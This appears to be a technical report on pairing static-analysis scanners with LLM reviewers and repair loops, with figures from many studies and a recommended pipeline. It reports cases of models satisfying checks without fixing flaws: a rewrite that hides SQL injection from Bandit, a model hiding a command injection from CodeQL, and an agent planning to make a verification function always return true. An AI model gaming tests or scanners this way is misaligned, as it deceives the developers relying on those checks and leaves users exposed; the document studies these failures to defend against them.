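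Kadam reports that, for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.67% of programs had security alerts before the loop and 13.79% after it, and that 86.99% had maintainability problems at the start. Blyth and colleagues report the same three figures for GPT-4o with three issues per round. The two studies used different models and different tools to count problems, so a chance match is very unlikely. Until someone explains the match, Kadam's alert counts are not independent support for the earlier result.

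### Revisions that add flaws

In the loop that Blyth and colleagues tested, 5% of proposed revisions introduced security problems. The loop rejected any revision that worsened the total score, but that score combined security with style. The penalty was 10 points for a low-severity security alert and 3 for a style problem, so a revision that added a low-severity flaw and fixed four style problems would have counted as an improvement. A team can avoid this by scoring security separately and rejecting any revision that adds a security alert.

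Revision without a scanner can do more damage. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla (2025) repeatedly asked a model to improve code and found 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) followed 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o. Even when the prompts asked for better security, security got worse in 28.6% of chains, sometimes because the model removed a validation step.

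Adding a scanner may not solve that problem. Kadam reports that a static-analysis check in the same study raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because its rules didn't detect missing defences. If the comparison used all 96 chains, the difference is eight chains, so the result is weak evidence that the check caused harm, though it doesn't suggest that the check helped.

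### When a clean scan ends the loop

Suppose the model answers Bandit's alert on `find_user` with this:

```python
parts = ["SELECT * FROM users WHERE id =", safe_id]
return db.execute(" ".join(parts))
```

Bandit's rule doesn't cover strings built this way, so the alert goes away. Ordinary lookups still work and the tests pass. The loop records a successful repair, but a visitor can still read the whole table. The model may not have intended this, since its instructions were to remove an alert.

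CodeQL has similar gaps. In one example from Cao and colleagues, it stopped detecting a real command injection in JavaScript after a model, which had been told to keep the flaw, changed the code to build the command by joining pieces from a list.

A clean scan can be weak evidence that code is secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, only 61% of the samples were secure, but CodeQL passed 80%, so at least 19 of every 80 samples it passed, or about 24%, were vulnerable. Semgrep passed 60%, close to the share that was secure, but only 65% of its reports matched the human-checked labels, so some of the samples it passed were also vulnerable. These were first scans, and a clean result is probably even weaker evidence after several rounds of editing to satisfy the scanner.

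### How GitHub tests its repairs

GitHub tests Copilot Autofix on more than 2,300 alerts from public projects where existing tests cover the flagged code. It applies each suggestion unedited and then asks four questions:

- Has the alert gone?
- Has the change caused new alerts?
- Has it introduced syntax errors that the scan can detect?
- Has the result of any existing test changed?

GitHub also checks many of the successful suggestions by hand. It warns that a suggestion may leave the vulnerability in place, remove only part of it or add a new one.

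None of the four automatic checks involves attacking the program. Cao and colleagues point out that a project's existing tests exercise the code's intended behaviour and rarely the flaw. If Bandit were the scanner, the joined list above would pass all four checks.

A newer version works as an agent. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) explains that Copilot explores the project, writes a fix, reruns CodeQL, tries again if necessary and opens a draft pull request for a person to review. This usually takes two to four minutes. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, the rerun uses only CodeQL's standard set of security queries. It therefore can't confirm fixes for alerts from the extended set or from the team's own rules.

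Other material about the product doesn't clearly distinguish alerts from flaws. Microsoft tells users that an alert closes after the next scan "if the fix removes the underlying vulnerability", but the scan can show only that the alert has gone. GitHub's *Found means fixed* reports a median of 28 minutes to commit an automatic fix, compared with 1.5 hours without one, but those times don't show whether the fixes worked.

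### From 354 alerts to 64 repaired programs

We can trace the alerts to their final outcome in Lunghi and colleagues' results for DeepSeek. Each case is one rule that interrupted the writing of one program, and the counts cover three benchmarks and three runs.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| A rule interrupted the model | 354 |
| The alert remained, or the program was secure even without feedback | 220 |
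| The alert vanished from a program that was insecure without feedback | 134 |
| Of these: the program hadn't worked without feedback either | 10 |
| Of these: the feedback broke the program | 32 |
| Of these: the program works but is still insecure | 28 |
| Of these: the program works and is secure | 64 |

A loop that stops at a clean scan would count all 134 programs as repaired, but only 64 of them work and are secure. Perfect functional tests would reject the 42 that don't work, leaving 92, of which 28 (30%) are still insecure. Some of those 28 may contain a second flaw unrelated to the alert, so the share of false repairs could be lower.

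The table understates the damage to working programs, because the 220 include programs that were secure without feedback but that the feedback broke. On BaxBench alone, the number of working applications fell from 166 to 121 over the three runs.

### Testing the attack and the ordinary use

To catch both kinds of failure, a team can write two tests before asking for the repair. Here the test database contains a user called Ann, whose number is 7:

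```python
client = app.test_client()

def test_attack():
    reply = client.get("/user", query_string={"id": "0 OR 1=1"})
    assert "Ann" not in reply.text

def test_lookup():
    reply = client.get("/user", query_string={"id": "7"})
    assert "Ann" in reply.text
```

The first test must fail on the original code. If it passes there, it doesn't reproduce the flaw and so can't confirm a repair. The second test must pass both before and after the repair.

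| Version of the query | Bandit | Attack test | Lookup test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alert | Fails | Passes |
| Pieces joined from a list | No alert | Fails | Passes |
| Placeholder inside quotation marks, `'?'` | No alert | Passes | Fails |
| Correct placeholder | No alert | Passes | Passes |

The third version is a plausible mistake. The database treats a question mark inside quotation marks as ordinary text, so every request ends in an error. GPT-4o made a comparable mistake in the study by Blyth and colleagues when it used a placeholder for a table name. SQL allows placeholders only for values, so that query can never run.

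No study here compares repair loops with and without an attack test, so the benefit of adding one is uncertain. The 28 insecure programs that still worked show that functional tests alone can miss vulnerabilities. One attack isn't enough either, since many patches in the follow-up to DARPA's competition stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests but were wrong. The team should try several attacks, including some that the model hasn't seen, and keep the model from editing the tests. Kadam cites an agent that planned during training to pass its tests by making a verification function always return true.

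A second analyser is a weaker safeguard. When Cao and colleagues added a pattern scanner to their two taint analysers, 53% of the flaw-hiding rewrites that every tool could be expected to handle still escaped all three. The second tool should at least work differently from the first. Bandit and Semgrep are a poor combination for Python because they share rules for the most common patterns, and their alert rates on RiskyPy rose and fell together in tests by Lunghi and colleagues.

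## Combining a scanner with an LLM reviewer

A team that has both a scanner and an LLM reviewer can connect them in five ways:

| Arrangement | What stops a change | Most it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Either can block | An alert from the scanner or the reviewer | Everything that either one finds |
| Both must agree | An alert from both about the same flaw | Only what both find |
| The model filters the scanner's alerts | A scanner alert that the model accepts | What the scanner finds |
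| The model receives the scan as evidence | The model's verdict | In principle, what either one finds |
| The model writes rules for the analyser | An alert from the analyser | What the analyser's rules can express |

The evidence favours running the scanner and the LLM reviewer separately and merging their findings. LLMs are useful for sorting the scanner's alerts and writing its rules, but an alert that an LLM rejects may still be real.

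### Either can block, or both must agree

Suppose a project has 100 flaws, of which the reviewer finds 80 and the scanner 30. The 80 is close to the best result in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), where eight agents found between 32.5% and 78.1% of 265 flaws in real code changes. The 30 is a fairly good result for a scanner with its standard rules. The number they find together depends on how much their finds overlap:

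- If the finds are nested, the reviewer also finds all 30 of the scanner's flaws, and the total is 80.
- If they are independent, the scanner finds 30% of the 20 flaws that the reviewer missed, and the total is 86.
- If the scanner happens to find all 20 of those flaws, the total is 100.

In these cases, the number of flaws found by both the scanner and the reviewer is 30, 24 or 10. That number and the number found by at least one of them always add up to 110, so each extra flaw caught under the "either" rule means one fewer caught under the "both" rule.

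Suppose the 100 flaws are in a project of 10,000 functions, each flaw in its own function. Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 sound functions and the scanner 1%. If these false alerts are independent, only about two sound functions are flagged by both tools.

| | Flaws found | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Scanner alone | 30 | 99 | 23% |
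| Either flags, nested finds | 80 | 295 | 21% |
| Either flags, independent finds | 86 | 295 | 23% |
| Either flags, least overlap | 100 | 295 | 25% |
| Both flag, independent finds | 24 | 2 | 92% |

The scanner adds 97 false alerts however many flaws it finds. With independent finds, the team reads about 16 false alerts for each extra flaw, and with nested finds it reads all 97 without finding any extra flaws. The "both" rule in the last row has a precision of 92% but misses 76 of the 100 flaws. Its precision also depends on the tools making different mistakes.

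#### When agreement means nothing

In *Friends or Foes?*, Ramires, Bashir and colleagues ran GPT-4o and the scanner SonarQube on 1,429 small PHP programs, about half of them open to SQL injection. SonarQube flagged 93 of the 716 vulnerable programs and 46 of the 713 safe ones. Their overlap counts show that GPT-4o also flagged all 139 of these programs. Requiring both tools to agree would therefore have removed none of SonarQube's false alerts, and accepting an alert from either tool would have caught no vulnerable program that GPT-4o missed. GPT-4o flagged 83% of the safe programs, so its agreement was almost no help in judging whether a SonarQube alert was correct.

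The study reports scores of up to about 100% for combinations of tools, but it counts a program as correctly judged if any of the tools was right. A team using the tools can't know which one to believe when they disagree.

#### 101 of 108 flaws

Newer tools overlap less in the flaws they find. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Snyk Code and several AI reviewers on 20 web applications with 108 known flaws. In most cases, a tool got credit only if it located both the source and the sink to within two lines. Snyk Code found 89 of the flaws, and Claude Code's built-in security review, using the model Opus 5, found 85. Together they found 101. The total would have been 89 if Snyk Code had found every flaw that Claude Code did, and about 104 if their finds had been independent, so these two tools were close to independent.

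Pairing Claude Code with the best other AI reviewer, a version of OpenAI's Codex Security, gave only 89. Snyk Code also took only 8 minutes for all 20 applications, while the AI reviewers scored on the same rule took 2.4 to 8.9 hours. However, the line rule lowers Codex Security's score because the tool often points to a line just above the dangerous call.

The researchers all work for Snyk, and the mix of flaws favours their product. Only three of the 108 flaws concern authorisation, and Snyk Code found none of those. Part of the scanner's contribution also came from Claude Code's built-in prompt, which excludes one type of flaw and has the model report two others only if it is extremely confident. When Tal and colleagues replaced that prompt on 19 of the applications, Claude Code found 93 of 105 flaws, and Snyk Code added 5 more, down from 16. A team should therefore check which flaws its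 reviewer's prompt excludes before paying for a second tool to find them.

The two tools produced 539 findings, 425 of them from Snyk Code, for their 101 flaws. Most of Snyk Code's unmatched findings were of types the benchmark doesn't cover, including 195 hard-coded credentials. Some of these may be real, but someone has to read them all.

#### Overlapping alerts and overlapping flaws

To judge the benefit of a second tool, a team needs to know how many of the alerts raised by only one tool are real, as well as how much the tools' alerts overlap. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined add-on packages for AI agents using two detectors. At least one detector flagged 12,847 packages, but both flagged only 128, and the paper concludes that the detectors complement each other. But two detectors that mostly raised false alerts would produce the same pattern.

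False positives matter most if an alert can block a merge. On tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions, Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs. But a flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than one picked at random. Blocking every flagged program would have stopped secure programs at nearly the same rate as insecure ones. It makes more sense to let either the scanner or the LLM reviewer raise a finding, and to block a merge only on findings that have further support.

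### Letting the model filter alerts

An LLM that filters a scanner's alerts can only remove them. If the scanner finds 30 of 100 flaws, the filtered list contains at most those 30, and fewer if the model rejects a real one.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, measured both effects on the artificial Java programs of the OWASP Benchmark. At least one of four scanners flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs (98.3%). Agents with access to the code but not the web then examined the flagged programs and decided whether each alert was real. The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model search and read a project. It left 6.3% of the safe programs flagged, compared with 23.0% when the same model answered a single prompt.

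The best combination also rejected 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. Nearly all of these losses were in a few types:

| Flaw type | Real flaws rejected |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie that a browser may send unencrypted | 50.0% |
| Untrusted data stored among trusted data | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

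The agent could check an injection flaw by following the data to see whether an attack was possible. It tended to dismiss other types of flaw, such as weak cryptography, as matters of good practice, or to assume protections that weren't there. Weak cryptography is among the flaws pattern scanners are best at finding, so the agent discarded some of their most useful alerts.

The last four types account for about 290 of the 314 losses. If the filter had skipped those types, it would have rejected only about 2% of the remaining flaws, but up to 297 false alerts would have stayed in the queue.

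Half of the benchmark's programs are flawed, a far higher share than in ordinary code. If a team had 1,000 alerts, 50 of them real, and the filter made mistakes at the same rates as on the benchmark, it would pass about 39 real alerts and 61 false ones. Precision would rise from 5% to 39%. At 15 minutes per alert, the team would save about 225 hours of reading but miss 11 real flaws. That loss may be acceptable to a team that would otherwise read none of the alerts, but not to one that already reads them all.

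#### Real projects

Xiong and Zhang also tried the agents on about 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects. They report that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alerts. The combination behind that figure also rejected two thirds of the real ones. These counts follow from the study's percentages, and the totals differ slightly because some runs didn't finish:

| Model and framework | False alerts removed | Real alerts rejected |
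|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

The sample is small, and one person labelled nearly all of it. But the differences are large enough to show that a filter's score for removing false alerts is meaningless unless we also know how many real alerts it removes.

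On 50 alerts from newer C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent did much better, removing 21 of 22 false alerts and rejecting only 1 of 28 real ones. With a single prompt, the same model removed 8 of the 22, whether or not the prompt included every file the agent had opened. The agent's advantage therefore came from investigating step by step, not from the extra text. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alerts were about unused variables. An agent can check these by searching for a later use of the variable, which is much easier than deciding whether an attack is possible.

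#### One verdict for two paths

Scanners often group related alerts, and a filter that gives one verdict per group can discard a real flaw along with a false alert. In the Flask application with two pages, `/user` and `/member` both lead to the query in `find_user`. If the scanner reports one alert for that query, the model might examine only the path from `/member`, where `clean_id` allows nothing but whole numbers, and reject the alert, discarding the real injection flaw on `/user` as well.

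Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades*, studied this problem with a scanner that attacks running websites. When the model judged whole groups of cases, the best setting removed 43% of the false alerts and kept 52% of all the flaws in the test. When the model judged each case separately and saw the site's actual response, it removed 48% of the false alerts and kept 55% of the flaws, or 62% with a better prompt. The test used two practice websites and only 91 scanner detections, so the exact gains are uncertain. In principle, though, judging cases separately can't do worse, because the model can still give every case in a group the same verdict.

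A team can also make it harder for the model to reject an alert. The system in *Agent Skills in the Wild* lets the model overturn a static finding only if its confidence is at least 0.8. On a validation set, this rule led the model to dismiss 23% fewer real problems. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) leaves the decision about each alert to a developer and uses the model only to explain the alert, using the project's own functions.

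### Giving the model the scan as evidence

In the fourth arrangement, the model reviews the code itself but sees the scanner's output first. *Trusting the Tool*, from October 2026, is the most careful test of how models use that output. It covers 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits in total.

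The researchers wrote a simple analyser that produces notes about each risky operation in a function. A note lists the checks that always run before the operation and any protection that the function doesn't guarantee. Suppose a function uses `pps_id` as an array index without checking that it isn't negative. A true note would be that nothing rules out a negative value. A false assurance would be that line 12 checks `pps_id >= 0`, when that line only returns an error code.

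The models audited functions under six conditions:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations that the repair affects
- only true notes about other operations
- false assurances, on vulnerable versions
- false alarms, on repaired versions, which deny that an existing check protects the operation

Reading the function is enough to refute either kind of false note. The main comparisons are between false and true notes about the same operations, so a difference shows the effect of the notes being false.

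#### True notes, false assurances and false alarms

True notes hardly improved accuracy. Showing all of them raised it by two percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to +7). Showing only the relevant ones raised it slightly more, but that gain could have been chance.

False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions to 64%, from 75% with true notes. Among seven models added later, detection fell by 19 percentage points for two, 14 for another and 13 for a fourth. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on repaired functions. For deepseek-chat, accuracy rose from 67% to 79%, because the alarm led the model to look for the check reported missing, and it found one.

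The models' answers suggest that an alarm gives a model something to look for, whereas an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. In ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed a false alarm in 78 of 97 answers but a false assurance in only 23 of 83. When asked to check every claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check without that instruction.

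The pattern didn't hold for every model. Qwen-plus disputed assurances at least as often as alarms, and kimi-k2.6 called nearly everything vulnerable regardless of the notes. To account for such tendencies, the researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim. Before running the seven later models, they recorded a prediction that assurances would move verdicts more. As predicted, assurances had the larger effect, by an average of 0.16 on a scale from −2 to 2, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

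This goes beyond what Shahriar and colleagues found in their tests, where an earlier "safe" or "vulnerable" verdict mostly changed how readily the models flagged code. Such a change would have given alarms and assurances equal influence.

The result on false alarms may not extend to scanner alerts, because each false alarm concerned a check that the model could find in the same function. Refuting a scanner's false alert on `find_user` might require code from a caller in another file, which these models didn't have access to. The same model also refuted 45% of the *true* concerns when asked to check them. Many of those concerns weren't vulnerabilities, but that rate is consistent with the loss of real flaws in the filtering study.

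#### Checking claims in a separate call

The researchers tried eight ways of presenting the notes. In one, they told the model to treat each assurance as a claim to verify, which raised detection from 64% to 82% when the assurances were false. On new functions, the gain shrank to seven percentage points and could have been due to chance. A team that tunes a prompt on a few dozen examples could easily overestimate its benefit in the same way.

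Checking the claims in a separate call before the audit worked better. This call compares every claim with the code and marks it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The audit then receives the remaining notes and a separate list of the refuted ones. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus the gain was six points, which could have been chance. Deleting the refuted claims helped deepseek-chat less in an earlier trial, so telling the model which claims the code contradicts seems to help.

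True notes were useful with only one method, in which the model first audited the function without them and then reconsidered its answer with them. This raised accuracy by five points. The researchers didn't repeat that result on new functions.

All of this concerns isolated functions and notes from a purpose-built analyser. Ordinary scanners mostly report alarms, but a pipeline can still give the reviewer a false assurance by reporting that the scan was clean, that a value has passed through a sanitiser or that no path reaches a sink. A clean result for `find_user` would be a false assurance if the scanner lacked a model of `texttools.tidy`.

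#### A real scanner and a real agent

Tal and colleagues tested the arrangement with an actual scanner by requiring Claude Code, running Opus 5 at medium effort, to call Snyk Code once during its review. It found 80 of the 108 flaws, with an average recall per application of 75.2%. Without the scanner, the same set-up reached about 76%.

Snyk Code alone had found 89 flaws, so the agent's results left out at least nine that it reports. The agent reported only 97 findings, and 82.5% of them matched a known flaw, the highest precision in the test. In effect, the agent filtered the scan's findings. The two tools had found 101 flaws between them when run separately, though Claude Code was at a higher effort setting.

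#### Why hints helped Thornton's reviewers

The models in Thornton's trial improved when given a scanner's hints, probably in part because the hints came with a second try. Every program in the trial was flawed and every hint was correct, so some of the improvement could also have come from the models becoming more likely to report flaws. *Trusting the Tool* includes repaired functions, where a greater tendency to report flaws lowers accuracy.

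The hints were also more direct than the notes. They identified a likely flaw and its line, while the notes described what a C function did or didn't guarantee and left the model to decide whether that was dangerous. The two results suggest that pointing a model to a real flaw can help it, but that a scanner's full output, with its false alerts and missed flaws, helps much less.

### OpenAI's case against starting from a scan

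OpenAI's security agent, Codex Security, doesn't receive a scanner's report. OpenAI gave three reasons in March 2026:

- A list of findings shows where another tool has already looked, so the agent may spend too much effort there and miss other kinds of flaw.
- Findings contain assumptions about which checks work and which data to trust. If these are wrong, they can turn an investigation into a choice between confirming and dismissing.
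- If the agent starts with a scanner's findings, its developers can't tell what it would have found by itself.

*Trusting the Tool* supports the second reason, at least for assumptions that something is safe. In OpenAI's example, the program checks an address before decoding it. An analyser that accepts the check would give the agent false assurance about the step that fails. The first reason is plausible but has less evidence, because Tal and colleagues found that the scan didn't help but didn't show that it made the agent look in fewer places. The third applies to any team that wants to know whether both tools are worth paying for.

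Codex Security starts from the repository and a description of likely threats. When it reaches a check in the code, it tries to break that check. It may copy a few lines into a small program and fuzz them, or use a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Where possible, it reproduces the attack in an isolated environment before reporting anything.

Tests of Codex Security by others have had mixed results. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Codex Security ended without reporting a flaw more often than direct review did, which is a natural drawback of requiring strong evidence. In the Snyk test, one version of Codex Security identified the right file for 80 of the 108 flaws but the right lines for only 34.

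None of OpenAI's reasons is an argument against running a scanner separately. OpenAI itself recommends scanners for enforcing coding standards, finding simple paths from source to sink and detecting known patterns across a lot of code.

### Having the model write rules for the analyser

The last arrangement uses the model to fill gaps in an analyser's lists of sources and sinks. The best-known example is IRIS, which Li and colleagues tested on Java projects. As *vEcho* (2026) describes it, a model first reads the functions that a project calls and labels possible sources and sinks. CodeQL then searches for paths between them, and the model judges whether each reported path is a false alarm. Fixed templates turn the model's labels into rules, so the model never writes a query.

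The extra labels do find more flaws. On a set of known Java vulnerabilities, IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 and CodeQL found 27, according to *Less Is More* (2026), which adds that IRIS also raised fewer false alerts. Later tests don't support that last point. Li and colleagues counted far more alerts from IRIS than from CodeQL, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QLCoder*, found IRIS less precise on 130 known flaws:

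| | Flaws found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| IRIS | 35.4% | 3.1% |
| QLCoder | 80.0% | 67.2% |

One likely reason is that IRIS adds sources and sinks but no sanitisers, so it creates new paths without any new way to rule them out.

*QLPro* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the rules too. The model labels each function three times, alongside different functions each time, and the system keeps the majority label. One copy of the model then writes a CodeQL rule for each pair of source and sink, and another suggests repairs if the rule doesn't compile. On ten Java projects with 62 known flaws, the system found 41, compared with 24 for CodeQL's own rules. It also found six previously unknown flaws, two of which others have confirmed.

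#### From a known flaw to a rule

QLCoder's 80% isn't comparable with the other two figures in the table, because QLCoder starts from a flaw that somebody has already found. It receives the public description and the repair, and has up to ten attempts to write a CodeQL query. A query succeeds if it meets three conditions:

1. It compiles and runs.
2. On the vulnerable version, it reports a path through the code that the repair changed.
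3. On the repaired version, it reports no such path.

QLCoder, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a successful query for 94 of 176 vulnerabilities (53.4%). It did worse on flaws published in 2025 (46.2%) than on older ones (57.7%), so the model's memory of published flaws may have helped a little. Each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average.

Such a query can find the same mistake elsewhere and catch it if it comes back. Wang and colleagues used one query to find two previously unknown bugs in other projects. Suppose a team has just repaired `find_user`, where the value had passed through `texttools.tidy`, a function CodeQL had no model for. A language model could write the missing library model from that one case, and CodeQL would then follow data through every other call to `tidy`.

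#### Where written rules fall short

A scanner applies a rule written by a model as consistently as any other rule, so it also repeats any mistakes in it. QLPro gives the model little more than each function's package, signature, documentation and part of its code, so names probably influence the labels. If a misleading name like `clean_id` led the model to mislabel a function once, the scanner would repeat the error on every run, even though it ignores most names itself.

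Adding sources and sinks also can't make an analysis find flaws that it has no way to express. *ARQ* (2026) points out that most C and C++ flaws depend on when memory is freed or on two pointers sharing an address, which taint analysis doesn't track. Missing authorisation often can't be expressed either, because there is no dangerous sink to label.

### A recommended order of checks

No study has tested a complete pipeline of this kind, so this order is based on results from separate experiments. The checks that use few resources run first, and the scanner's and reviewer's results stay separate until both have finished.

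| Step | What its output may be used for | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the scanner on the change | Rules that the team has tested on its own code may block a merge. Other alerts go to step 3. A clean scan is not evidence for any later step. | It stops reporting a saved example of a known flaw, or developers dismiss most alerts from a blocking rule. |
| 2. Run the LLM reviewer without the scan | Its findings go to step 3. | It flags repaired code about as often as flawed code. |
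| 3. Have an agent check each finding separately, with access to the whole project | Putting findings in order, but not deleting them. | Real flaws turn up in a sample of the findings it ranked lowest. |
| 4. Try the attack with a test or fuzzer | A successful attack blocks the merge. A failed attempt settles nothing. | The test passes on code that the team knows is flawed. |
| 5. Ask a person about the rest | Accepting or dismissing a finding, with a written reason. | The queue keeps growing, or the person almost always follows the agent's ranking. |
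| 6. Have a model write a rule for each confirmed flaw | The rule joins step 1 if it flags the flawed version and not the repaired one. | It raises many alerts that people dismiss. |

Step 3 should handle each path separately, even if the scanner groups several under one alert. It should leave findings about weak cryptography, weak hashing and cookie settings in their original order, since the agent in the filtering study judged these poorly. Findings about missing authorisation still need a person or a written requirement.

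A small random sample in step 3 can miss the real flaws that the filter rejected. In the example with 1,000 alerts, the filter rejected 900, of which 11 were real. If the team read 60 of the 900 at random, it would miss all 11 about half the time and might conclude that the filter was safe. The team would learn more by taking most of the sample from the flaw types that the agent rejects most often, and by adding a few known flaws to the queue to see where the agent ranks them.
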